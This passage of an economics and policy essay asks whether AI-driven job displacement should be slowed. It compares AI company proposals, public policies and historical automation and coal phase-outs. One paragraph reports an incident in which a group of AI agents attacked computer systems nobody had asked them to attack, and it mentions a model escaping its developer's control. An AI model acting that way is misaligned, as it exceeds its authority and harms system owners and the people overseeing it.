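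Anthropic, Amodei's company, also pledged $350 million alongside the framework: $200 million for research, including large trials of promising policies, and $150 million for a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers. The total is about $35 for each of the 10 million extra people who would be unemployed at 10% unemployment, though that comparison is unfair to a research fund, which might find a cheap way to help millions of people. But the pledge doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing anything, and none of the money goes directly to people who lose their jobs.

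Anthropic accepts some responsibility for its own conduct. It says that firms, including Anthropic, should choose the path that gives workers room to adapt "where possible". It offers its business customers training, encourages them to use Claude to make their staff more capable, and publishes data on how people use it. It wants the government to require all AI companies to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers. It also says it is willing to pay its fair share of taxes.

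These commitments cover help, information and steering. Anthropic promises nothing about the timing, price or permitted uses of its models for workers' sake, and it gives competition as the reason. Competition is a fair reason not to wait much longer than its rivals, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't use part of any lead it has to delay a release, or sell a product in stages when nobody else is ready to offer one.

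### What do OpenAI and Google propose?

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April, lists a national wealth fund, higher taxes on capital, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and a safety net that expands automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. The threshold resembles Anthropic's tiers, but it would trigger only cash, training and wage insurance. None of the twenty ideas is meant to slow displacement. Two might speed it up, since OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as essential infrastructure and to expand the electricity grid quickly.

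Some of the ideas could slow displacement indirectly. Giving workers a formal say in how their employer uses AI might delay some job cuts. OpenAI also suggests turning productivity gains into better pay or shorter hours, including a shorter week with no loss of pay, which TechRadar covers in *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. If an assistant let 80 insurance clerks do the work of 100, the insurer could keep all 100 and cut their week from 40 hours to 32. That would save every job, but the insurer's wage bill would stay the same and it would also have to pay for the assistant. It would need a subsidy, a union contract or a law to make that choice.

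OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models, and had received more than 400 responses by June. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Fortune that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the outcome of the debate (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that many of the proposals could become politically realistic only after severe disruption. Anthropic's higher tiers have the same problem.

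Google has proposed less. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) recommends better data on jobs, more training, and stronger unemployment benefits and wage insurance if unemployment rises. Its workforce section has nothing about slowing displacement, and the company thinks "the greatest risk of all" would be to miss out on AI's benefits. Wall's *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition* lists more than twenty bills that Google supports, which would measure AI's effects, train workers or encourage more businesses to adopt AI. Unions instead want more bargaining power and stronger protections for workers, according to Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026).

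The companies' forecasts explain some of these differences. Google expects AI to change far more jobs than it replaces, so it sees less need to slow displacement. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a study of 921 occupations, argues that a job may survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers want to deal with a person or because lower prices increase demand. Anthropic, whose leaders have given the starkest warnings, is the only one of the three companies that has said it would support rules to slow displacement.

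### Which public policies would slow displacement?

*Retention credits* would do so most directly. Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks plans to dismiss 40, and the government offers it $10,000 for every clerk it keeps. If the insurer then dismisses only 20, the government pays $800,000 to save 20 jobs, or $40,000 each, because it also pays for the 60 clerks the insurer would have kept anyway. Anthropic's version would be cheaper, since it would cover only staff who move into "substantially different roles". But an insurer could collect the money by renaming its claims clerks "claims advisers" without changing their work. Anthropic itself warns about fraud and about propping up unproductive firms.

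Another objection is that these credits slow the creation of new jobs. A growing home-care company may want to hire 20 of the clerks, but the credit encourages the insurer to keep them. The insurer also gets a subsidy that a new company with no staff to retain doesn't. This matters most when unemployment is low and employers are competing for workers. At 10% unemployment, the care company would have plenty of other applicants, so it would lose little if the insurer kept the 20 clerks.

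Anthropic nevertheless puts the credits in its 5% tier. Starting early makes some sense, since employers can't retain people they have already dismissed. But the credits would be easier to defend if they lasted a year or two for each worker and covered only occupations that were shrinking quickly. Anthropic also says it would expect to withdraw some of its early measures if demand for human work fell permanently, because those measures could tie people's incomes even more closely to having a job.

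Under wage insurance, if a clerk who earned $60,000 takes a job at $45,000, the government might pay her half the difference, $7,500 a year, for two years. Amodei lists this among policies that can slow or reduce displacement, but it doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her. It helps her afford to take another job sooner, which raises the reallocation rate and could be just as valuable. She gets no help from it if she can't find any job. American evidence that Anthropic cites suggests that wage insurance gets more people into work and pays for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

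A tax on automation would make it more expensive to replace people. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that Bill Gates suggested a robot tax almost ten years ago to slow automation and pay for retraining. Legislators in New York have introduced bills that would tax companies for replacing workers or take away their subsidies. These taxes are hard to target. A tax on all use of AI would also make medical tools and assistants for clerks more expensive, and if the tax applies to layoffs caused by AI, employers will give another reason for them.

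Anthropic mentions levies on AI use only in its highest tier, as one way to pay for income support. A tax meant to slow displacement should start earlier. Lehr and Restrepo's tax, for example, would start high and fall to zero as people left the threatened jobs. A tax introduced after unemployment has passed its record high could raise money for displaced workers, but it would be too late to give most of them time to move to other work.

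*Brakes* is Brookings' word for measures that slow the automation of jobs without discouraging people from using AI. Several American states already have some:

- Illinois passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.
- California and a number of other states require human judgment in some sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment.
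- Bills in several states would make employers assess the effects on workers before they automate important parts of a job.

These laws apply whichever company built the AI, so an employer can't avoid them by switching developers. But their main purpose is often to protect patients or students, and they may not save many jobs. If a law requires a person to approve each decision on a claim, one clerk could approve 500 a day. A complete ban would save more jobs, but it has no natural end date and might keep a bad service going long after the workers it protected had retired.

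Measures that slow displacement are also likely to protect workers who already have influence. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 after a long strike. Fewer than 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and Brookings found that people in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one. Insurance clerks would find it much harder to get a law like the one in Illinois.

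Rules for employers still have an important advantage over rules for developers. If Congress made American developers delay their models, an insurer in Ohio could buy a Chinese one. If Congress instead taxed or limited the replacement of clerks, the rule would apply to the insurer whichever model it used. Such a rule would largely solve the problem of rival developers, and it is compatible with Anthropic's call for rules "at the firm level". The remaining competition is between employers in different countries. A hospital can't easily move its nurses' work abroad, but an insurer could send its claims to an office in a country without such a rule.

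### Is Anthropic already calling for a slowdown?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had begun to help build more powerful AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. And in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable group could do enormous damage within a year. Protecting workers was not his main reason, and he mentioned economic disruption only once, in a list of risks.

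His plan had three steps:

- Each leading developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

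This would slow improvements in the most capable models, whereas a duty to pace displacement concerns how quickly AI takes over people's work. If every developer stopped improving its models tomorrow, insurers could go on replacing clerks for years with the models they can already buy. And selling claims software in stages would do nothing to stop a dangerous model from escaping its developer's control. Slowing model improvements would mainly help people whose work AI can't do yet.

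Amodei's position on safety is still hard to reconcile with the claim that a firm that slows down alone loses its market. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also said a company can influence its rivals by going first. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices.

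It makes sense to treat safety differently, because if Anthropic spends three months making a model safer, that model is safer whatever its competitors do. But the clerks gain nothing if Anthropic delays claims software for three months and a competitor doesn't. Competitors may also be less likely to copy a delay than safety work. Customers want safe models, but an insurer that hopes to save money on clerks has no reason to prefer a developer that makes it wait. Engineers might prefer such a developer, and they are the people Amodei's method relies on.

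The response to the September essay at least shows that rivals don't always reject a common pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both reacted favourably. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone might help the leader stay ahead, which is another reason for a legislature to write the rules.

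Amodei wrote that earlier proposals to pause AI made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Anyone who wants to slow displacement should also explain how they would use the time. An extra year could help insurance clerks if colleges warned students that the trade was shrinking, insurers stopped replacing people who left, and states repaired the benefit systems that broke down during the pandemic. If none of this happened, most of the clerks would get another year's pay and then face the same search for work.

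## What happened when labour-saving machines were brought in slowly?

Extra time has helped some workers much more than others. American telephone companies took nearly sixty years to replace local switchboard operators with dial equipment. Dockers on the Pacific coast and newspaper printers in New York kept machines out for years, then accepted them under agreements that protected people who already had jobs. British handloom weavers had no such agreement, and their trade took about forty years to disappear.

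| | Who controlled the pace | How long it took | What existing workers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Regional telephone companies | 1919–1978 nationally, but minutes in each exchange | Occasional help finding other work |
| Pacific coast dockers | The union until 1960, then employers | Two agreements covering 1961–1971 | Job guarantees, early retirement, lump sums |
| New York printers | The union until 1974, then publishers | Four years from agreement to the last hot-metal issue of the *Times* | Guaranteed jobs for life |
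| Cotton handloom weavers | Nobody; each mill owner decided separately | About 1820–1860 | Poor relief, if they qualified |

### Why did AT&T take so long to replace its operators?

In the early twentieth century, operators, usually young women, connected Americans' telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger had invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, which controlled most of the country's telephone system, didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It finished the conversion in June 1978, when Santa Catalina Island in California changed to dialling.

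Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's records to explain why the company was slow to replace its operators. It delayed for practical reasons, not to protect the operators. Early switches were no cheaper or better than operators. Even after the switches improved, AT&T had to change almost everything around them, including handsets, directories, billing and sometimes whole buildings. For example, callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial and had callers dial the first three letters of the name.

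The machines also saved much more in large cities than in villages. There are 4,950 possible connections among 100 subscribers, and about a billion among 45,000. Operators in a big city had to pass calls between many switchboards, while one or two women could run a village exchange. The Depression slowed installation in the 1930s, and a wartime shortage of copper stopped it in the 1940s.

AT&T's engineers began recommending dial equipment for large cities in 1917, but its regional companies decided when to convert each exchange, so similar towns could change at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dialling in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Customers often helped pay for the equipment, because the companies cited its cost when they asked regulators to let them charge more.

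The change was slow across the country, but in each town the company switched the telephone exchange over in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. One exchange described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1932) converted almost completely between 1926 and 1927. It had 244 experienced operators in 1926 and 120 in 1930, although it handled 12% more local calls. The Bureau estimated that full conversion removed about two-thirds of operators' jobs.

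Companies could in theory have avoided most dismissals by not replacing women who left, but they needed operators to run the old switchboards until the last day. The Bureau found that preparing for the change temporarily required more operators. As many as 40% resigned each year, and at that rate an exchange with 100 operators that stopped hiring three years ahead would have had about 22 left by the changeover. High turnover also did little for women who had made a career of the job and had no plans to resign.

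### What happened to the operators?

Feigenbaum and Gross (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024) used the uneven timetable to measure how the machines affected women's work. They dated the changeovers from AT&T's records and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dialling before the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually converted all at once, which makes before-and-after comparisons easier.

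To learn what happened to existing operators, they had to find the same women in the next census, ten years later. This is difficult because many of the women had married and changed their surnames. Feigenbaum and Gross solved the problem with family trees that amateur genealogists had posted on the website FamilySearch, and traced about 27,000 operators. They then compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods:

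effect of dialling = (operators − similar women, in cities that converted) − (operators − similar women, in cities that did not)

The first difference removes anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump. Subtracting the second difference also removes the ways operators' lives usually differed from other women's.

Operators in cities that converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later. The machine removed most of the jobs, but the difference was this small because many of the women would have left within ten years anyway. The changeover reduced their chance of staying in the occupation by about a third.

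Ten years later, operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than comparable operators in cities without dialling. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Women who kept working ended up in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of their counterparts in cities without dialling. Some, especially the older ones, moved to another city.

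Telephone companies sometimes asked local businesses to help find work for displaced operators. A federal survey of 78 women displaced from these jobs in two cities found that after a year, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including in shops, offices and factories. The other 27 were doing neither. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

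### What happened to the young women who came after them?

To study later generations, Feigenbaum and Gross compared young women in cities that had not yet converted with young women in each city before and after it converted. They looked at white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T hired most of its operators.

The number of operators in this group fell by 50 to 80% immediately after a changeover. The lost jobs made up about 2% of the group's employment at any one time. But because turnover was high, perhaps 10 to 15% of a generation might otherwise have held one of these jobs at some point.

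Even so, the proportion of young women in work hardly changed. The estimate is an increase of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. That margin is too wide to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs, which was equal to about 0.7% of young women in the group. But there is no sign of the much larger fall that people feared at the time.

Young women found work mainly as secretaries and typists, who earned about as much as operators, and in restaurants, which paid less. Teenagers were more likely to take restaurant jobs, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. Much of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, though they could not rule out a change of as much as 10%.

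New jobs did not appear everywhere. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after a changeover. The results may also depend on who the operators were. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and white women could probably get office jobs that employers would not offer to Black women.

This study is good evidence about sudden change in one city at a time, but it doesn't show how much the slow national timetable helped. That would need a comparison with a country that converted every exchange in 1920. The timetable probably helped somewhat, since AT&T could move some operators to exchanges that still needed them. Telephone use was also growing so fast that the company's operator workforce did not peak until the late 1940s, at more than 350,000, according to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*. Price (2019) stresses in *Goodbye, Operator* that operators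 kept their jobs for decades after the technology arrived. But Lowell's extra 14 years before conversion helped an operator in Lawrence only if she could get a job in Lowell.

### The dockers who sold their work rules

Dockers on the Pacific coast had much more control over their work than telephone operators did. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules that limited how much cargo went into each sling, set how many men worked in a gang, and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. By the late 1950s, employers were pressing hard for change, and Harry Bridges, the union's leader, thought it would be better to sell these rules than to lose them one at a time.

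The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) set out a bargain between the union and the association, which represented the employers. The employers could introduce labour-saving machines and stop using men they didn't need. In return, workers would get a series of benefits to protect them "against the impact of the machines", as quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*.

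The employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, or $27.5 million in all. About $3 million of each year's payment went towards early retirement, lump sums for men who retired after long service, and death benefits, which the union called the men's "share of the machine". The other $2 million backed a promise that dockers would not lose their jobs or most of their pay because of machines. The promise covered work lost to new methods but not to a slump in trade. Cargo grew so much in the early 1960s that employers never had to pay anything under the pay guarantee.

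The agreement shared the gains only with A men, those who were fully registered when the union signed it. Casual workers and B men, who got work only after the A men had taken theirs, had no claim on the fund. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, an account by a critic of the union's leadership, argues that both groups also bore most of the extra strain. They usually worked in the ships' holds, where employers had sped up the work most, while older A men worked on the decks and docks.

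Many A men became unhappy too. When the union negotiated a second agreement in 1966, 42% of them voted against it. Shipping containers then spread faster than the negotiators had expected in 1960. In 1971, the union demanded more control over packing and unpacking containers and a full week's work or pay, and its members went on strike for more than four months. The settlement guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18.

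Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967, later judged the bargain a success. In a passage that Air Freight News quotes, he wrote that dockers had accepted the machines partly because they made the work easier, and that the men's setback had been "only temporary". Fairley had helped to negotiate the first agreement, so he was partly judging his own work. His verdict is more convincing for the A men, who could retire early with a lump sum or stay on with some protection, than for the casual workers, who could do neither.

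This case is weaker support for slowing down machines than it first appears. The union had been slowing them down before 1960, and it gave up that power in return for money and security. The agreement made the docks change faster but let the number of A men shrink more gradually through retirement.

### The printers who got jobs for life

New York's newspaper printers made a similar bargain, but after a much longer fight. Many of them worked Linotype machines, which cast each line of text in hot metal as the operator typed it. By the early 1960s, publishers wanted to use computers and punched tape to set type with fewer people. The printers' union, led by Bertram Powers, struck for 114 days over automated typesetting in 1962–63, according to The New York Sun's *Bert Powers, 84, Headed Union of Typographers*.

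The union continued to resist after the strike. The *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, but the union demanded half the wage savings. The paper's publisher, Dorothy Schiff, refused and got rid of the computer. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that this worried the journalists' union almost as much as the publishers, because reporters would also lose their jobs if more papers closed.

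Four of the city's seven main daily papers had disappeared by 1967. Strikes and high printing costs were only part of the reason. Television and the move to the suburbs were also taking away readers and advertisers. But a printer whose paper closed was no better off than one whose employer had bought a computer, and many other people lost their jobs in the closures too.

By 1974, the printers had less power to stop the machines. The previous September, Powers had gone to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman about a new typesetting machine called the Compstar. According to an account in History of Information, the salesman said it was good enough to make unionised printers irrelevant. When the union struck against the *Daily News* in May 1974, the paper was able to print two million copies a day without the printers.

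Powers still won substantial job protection. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports that the agreement of 29 July 1974 effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*. In return, the publishers could automate as fully as they liked. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The *Times* produced its last Linotype issue on 2 July 1978.

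The publishers paid for the guarantee by employing printers they no longer needed. Suppose a paper guarantees the jobs of 800 printers, needs only 300 after it automates, and loses 5% of its printers each year to retirement and other jobs. At $20,000 a year each, the 500 it doesn't need cost $10 million in the first year. After ten years, 479 printers are left, and the 179 it doesn't need cost about $3.6 million a year. The paper saves money from the start if it finds other useful work for some of them, but most of the savings come as people leave.

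An employer can speed this up by paying workers to leave. After a long dispute in the 1990s, Detroit newspapers offered about 90 workers with lifetime guarantees $70,000 each to retire early, according to the communications workers' union, CWA. If all 90 had accepted, it would have cost about $6.3 million. The offer shows that employers could still find such guarantees expensive many years after the machines arrived, though it doesn't show what the New York guarantees cost.

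The New York printers kept their wages, though many lost the skilled work they had spent years learning. The contract offered nothing to young people who might have become apprentices. Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2021) found that between the 1950s and the late 1960s, New York unions of printers, dockers, electricians and others had some success in protecting their members' jobs, but less in keeping blue-collar jobs for the next generation.

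The next generation was not necessarily worse off. A teenager who couldn't become a printer in 1980 may have found a better job, just as many young women found office work after the switchboards closed. Nobody seems to have tracked would-be printers or dockers the way Feigenbaum and Gross tracked young women, so it is hard to know.

### The handloom weavers, whose trade kept growing

Edmund Cartwright, an English clergyman, patented a power loom in 1785. It worked badly, and his weaving business failed. Other inventors spent the next few decades improving the loom. Nobody planned how quickly mills should adopt it, and mill owners bought it when they thought it would pay.

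The numbers of handloom weavers below are the statistician George Wood's estimates for the British cotton industry. The wages, from Eric Hobsbawm's *The Age of Revolution* (1962), are weekly averages for Bolton, a cotton town in Lancashire. There were 20 shillings in a pound.

| Date | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Weekly wage in Bolton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1795 | | Very few | 33 shillings |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Very few | |
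| 1813–15 | | 2,400 | 14 shillings |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,000 | |
| About 1830 | 240,000 | 55,000 | 5½ shillings |
| 1840 | 123,000 | | |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 | |
| 1860 | 10,000 | | |

Weavers' wages had fallen by more than half by 1815, before power looms could have had much effect. In the 1790s, spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, and weavers were in great demand. But a beginner could learn to weave plain cotton in a few weeks, so many people took it up, including farm workers, Irish migrants and, after 1815, soldiers returning from the Napoleonic Wars. The historian E. P. Thompson argued that this overcrowding, and the loss of customs that had limited entry to the trade, ruined weavers' pay before the machines arrived. Prices also fell after the wars, so wages bought more in 1830 than these figures suggest, but not nearly enough to make up for the drop.

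Power looms then made it impossible for handloom weavers' pay to recover. The weavers had to compete with the mills on price, so each improvement in the machines pushed their pay lower. The same happens in Lehr and Restrepo's model, although, unlike in the model, the weavers' trade did not start shrinking when wages fell.

Between 1815 and 1830, handloom weavers' wages in Bolton fell by about 60%, yet there were as many handloom weavers in 1830 as in 1820, so new weavers must have replaced those who died or left. Low pay helped handlooms survive because it gave mill owners less reason to buy machines. Some employers ran their power looms all the time and gave handloom weavers the extra work when business was good, so the weavers lost work in slumps. Weavers' children often took up weaving because their families needed the money. By 1840, when half the jobs had gone, a boy who had started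 at 14 in 1820 was only 34.

Parliament rejected weavers' requests for a minimum wage in 1808 and again in the 1830s. In Lancashire in 1826, crowds smashed about a thousand power looms, but this did little to slow the looms' spread. In 1841, a royal commission advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. This was sensible advice, but it would have done far more good in 1820, when tens of thousands of people had yet to become weavers.

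Weavers and their families paid for most of the change through lower wages, and local ratepayers paid for some of it through poor relief. People everywhere got cheaper cloth. Historians disagree about how the weavers fared in the end. Duncan Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), thought that most of them found other work fairly quickly in Lancashire's growing economy once the trade collapsed. Thompson was much more pessimistic. Either way, the new weaving mills preferred to hire women and teenagers, so a weaver's daughter was more likely to get a job there than the weaver was.

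### Did going slowly protect anybody?

Existing workers did best where they had the power to hold up production. The dockers could stop ships from loading, and the printers had stopped newspapers from appearing. Employers paid them to give up that power, and the printers' experience in 1974 suggests that workers should bargain before a machine takes that power away. The telephone operators had much less of it, because company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s. The weavers also had little, because they worked in thousands of separate cottages and trade unions were illegal until 1824.

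A slow decline did not protect the weavers, because pay fell and recruitment continued. Replacing the operators took sixty years nationally, but women in each city still lost their jobs overnight. Faster change might have been worse for both groups, so these cases do not show that slowing down is useless. They suggest that what matters to a worker is the pace in her own town and occupation, and whether she has warning, an income or another job to go to.

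The dockers' and printers' agreements are better evidence for compensation and job guarantees than for introducing machines slowly. They let employers change their methods quickly but cut the protected workforce only slowly. Such agreements are worth copying where employers are profitable enough to pay for them, but they tend to exclude the people with the weakest claim on the employer, like the B men and the casual workers on the docks.

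None of these agreements helped the people who came next. The young women who might have become operators seem to have managed well without one because other employers wanted to hire them, though they did less well where the Depression had left few jobs. The weavers' successors needed to know early enough that they should learn a different trade, which is much cheaper to provide than a job guarantee.

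No inventor or machine maker set the pace in any of the four cases. Strowger sold his switches mainly to AT&T's small competitors, and Cartwright couldn't run his own mill at a profit. The Compstar salesman had a machine that could replace the printers, but the union and the publishers decided when that would happen. AT&T comes closest to an exception, because it owned Western Electric, which made its switches. But it also employed the operators, and its regional companies chose when to install the switches to suit their own business. No supplier held back a machine for the workers' sake, so the cases don't show whether doing so would have helped.

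## Do comparisons with planned phase-outs hold for AI?

At Davos in January 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, used the example of truck drivers to argue for gradual change. He imagined that AI could immediately take over all two million commercial trucks in the United States, which would save lives and fuel. But he expected civil unrest if the drivers went from earning $150,000 a year to perhaps $25,000 in their next jobs. "So therefore, phase it in," he said, according to a World Economic Forum transcript (2026).

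In an interview, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* asked JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon if he wanted the government to stop the bank from laying people off. Dimon replied that the bank would agree to this if it was necessary "to save society". Fore (2026), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*, took this as support for a ban. But when Minton Beddoes pressed him, Dimon said no. He said he would rather see local incentives for companies to retrain people and slow down.

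Dimon used the example again in February, when he told investors that JPMorgan had already displaced some people with AI and offered them other jobs (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*). By July he wanted people to stop being "breathless" about job losses (Revell 2026, *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*).

Applied to office work, the truck example becomes an argument by analogy:

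1. It would be wrong to replace two million truck drivers at once, even though driverless trucks would save lives and money.
2. It would be wrong because the drivers would lose their livelihoods faster than they could find comparable ones.
3. AI could do the same to millions of office workers.
4. No difference between the two groups matters enough to change the conclusion.
5. So AI should replace office workers gradually too.

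The first premise is open to question. Crashes involving large trucks kill more than 5,000 Americans a year. Suppose that making all trucks driverless would prevent 1,000 of those deaths a year. If a tenth of the trucks switched at the start of each year, rather than all of them at the start of the first, about 4,500 more people would die over the decade.

Compensation would protect the drivers without anyone else losing their life. Drivers of heavy trucks typically earned about $57,000 in 2024, far less than Dimon's figure. Making up the difference between that and $25,000 for two million drivers would be expensive, initially costing $64 billion a year.

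Dimon's own reason for going slowly was the risk of unrest, which has little to do with what anybody owes the drivers. That reason would favour people who can block a motorway over translators who work alone at home. The second premise gives a better reason because it applies to both groups.

The conclusion also leaves open who should slow the change. Dimon was thinking of governments and of employers like JPMorgan. He did not suggest that the companies building the software should hold it back.

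Nobody has yet phased in driverless trucks on this scale, so the example can't show whether the idea works. Several countries have carried out phase-outs, in which a product, industry or kind of job is ended gradually and according to a plan. The most developed plans are for coal.

### How did Spain and Germany plan the end of coal?

Both countries drew on the idea of a just transition, which holds that when a society makes a change for everybody's benefit, the workers who lose their jobs should not bear the burden alone and should have a say in how the change happens. Tony Mazzocchi, an American union leader who represented oil, chemical and nuclear workers, promoted an early version of the idea. The US government already had a "Superfund" for cleaning up toxic waste sites, and he wanted a similar fund to support workers while they studied for new careers. The preamble to the 2015 Paris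 Agreement on climate change also mentions a just transition.

The principle calls for support and consultation, which don't have to be slow. Spain's mines closed quickly. In 2010 the European Union decided that governments could keep subsidising unprofitable coal mines only until the end of 2018, and only if the mines then closed. In October 2018, about two months before the deadline, the Spanish government reached an agreement with mining unions and employers. Miners could retire from the age of 48. Younger miners would get severance pay, retraining and work restoring old mine sites, and the government promised about €250 million for mining areas.

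Most of the remaining mines closed that December, and more than a thousand people lost their jobs. Coal's share of Spain's electricity fell from about 14% in 2018 to around 1% by 2024. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found that in the 2019 election the governing Socialists gained about 1.8 percentage points in coal-mining municipalities, compared with similar places. The agreement seems to have been popular, but we can't tell from votes how many of the younger miners found good jobs.

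Germany planned a much slower change. The Bundestag's *Kohleausstiegsgesetz* (2020), the law on ending coal power, limits the capacity of coal plants on the electricity market to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2022, 17 by April 2030 and zero by the end of 2038. Between those dates, the limit falls by the same amount each year.

Three groups receive money:

- Coal regions get €41.09 billion between 2020 and 2038 for things like roads, railways and research centres, according to IWH's *Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden* (2026).
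- Workers who lose their jobs at 58 or older can get an allowance for up to five years, until they draw a pension. The government's draft of the law, published by the Bundestag, justified this as protecting workers' legitimate interests.
- Plant owners get more than €4 billion in compensation. But since 2024, the regulator has been able to order further closures of hard-coal and small lignite plants without paying for them.

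Germany's coal plants are closing ahead of schedule. Owners had retired more than 14 gigawatts by the end of 2025, about a third of the capacity that existed when the deal was made, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Driven by markets, Germany's coal exit remains on track amid energy crisis*. In September 2026 the regulator announced that closures had gone well beyond the target for 2029, so it did not need to order any more that year (Bundesnetzagentur's *Coal phaseout* (2026)). Wind and solar power are now much cheaper than coal power, and coal plant owners must also pay for their carbon emissions. Hauke Hermann of the Öko-Institut, a research organisation, told Clean Energy Wire that coal power might end as early as 2031.

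Money for the regions has arrived more slowly. IWH and RWI (2025), two economic research institutes that evaluate the programme for the government, found that officials had committed about 60% of the money but paid out only 5.5%, or €2.2 billion. The low payout is less worrying because most of the money is for lignite (brown coal) regions, where some plants can run until 2038. But if those plants also close early, the new railways and research centres may open too late for many of the people they were meant to help.

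A lignite worker who was 45 in 2020 will be 63 if her plant closes in 2038, and can draw the allowance until her pension starts. If the plant closes in 2031, she will be 56, two years too young to qualify. In November 2026, the opposition members of parliament Böttger, Wissler and colleagues raised a similar worry in *Soziale Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg*. They asked whether lower use of coal plants would affect workers' access to the allowance, and whether the government would keep its promise that nobody would be left without work.

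Good evidence on how Germany's coal phase-out has affected workers is hard to find. The government missed its 2022 deadline for a review that should have covered those effects, and then missed the August 2026 deadline too. It now expects to publish a review in 2027, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Government pushes German coal exit stocktake to 2027*.

Germany's coal phase-out law, which some people cite as a model for AI, sets a maximum for coal power each year. Owners are mostly free to close plants sooner, so the timetable never guaranteed anyone a job until 2038. A law to slow displacement by AI would instead need to set a minimum for the work that people still do.

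### How is AI different from coal?

| Difference | Coal | AI | Effect on a duty to pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | Coal does harm | AI is useful | Weakens it, especially for medical uses |
| Who decides the timing | Mainly the state, at least on paper | Developers and adopters | Moves part of it to them |
| Who loses work | One industry in known places | Perhaps many occupations, almost anywhere | Strengthens the reason for it, but makes it harder to carry out |
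| Other work | Available to many, though less in some regions | Uncertain | Strengthens it if work is scarce for a while, weakens it if work never returns |
| Who pays | Mostly taxpayers | Nobody has agreed to | Moves the cost towards those who gain |

Germany is closing coal plants because burning coal damages the climate and people's health. The state is taking away some people's jobs to benefit everybody else, so it owes them support, much as a tax agency owes something to staff who moved house because it had promised to keep an office open. Governments have not ordered insurers to replace their clerks with AI, so the clerks have a weaker claim of this kind, although Mill would still have wanted the state to look after them.

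On the other hand, phasing out coal slowly means more pollution. Germany accepted that, partly to protect coal workers and partly to keep its electricity supply reliable. If it is reasonable to accept extra pollution for workers' sake, it seems reasonable to accept slightly more expensive insurance for a few years while insurers adopt AI more slowly. Making patients wait for a better diagnosis would be much harder to justify.

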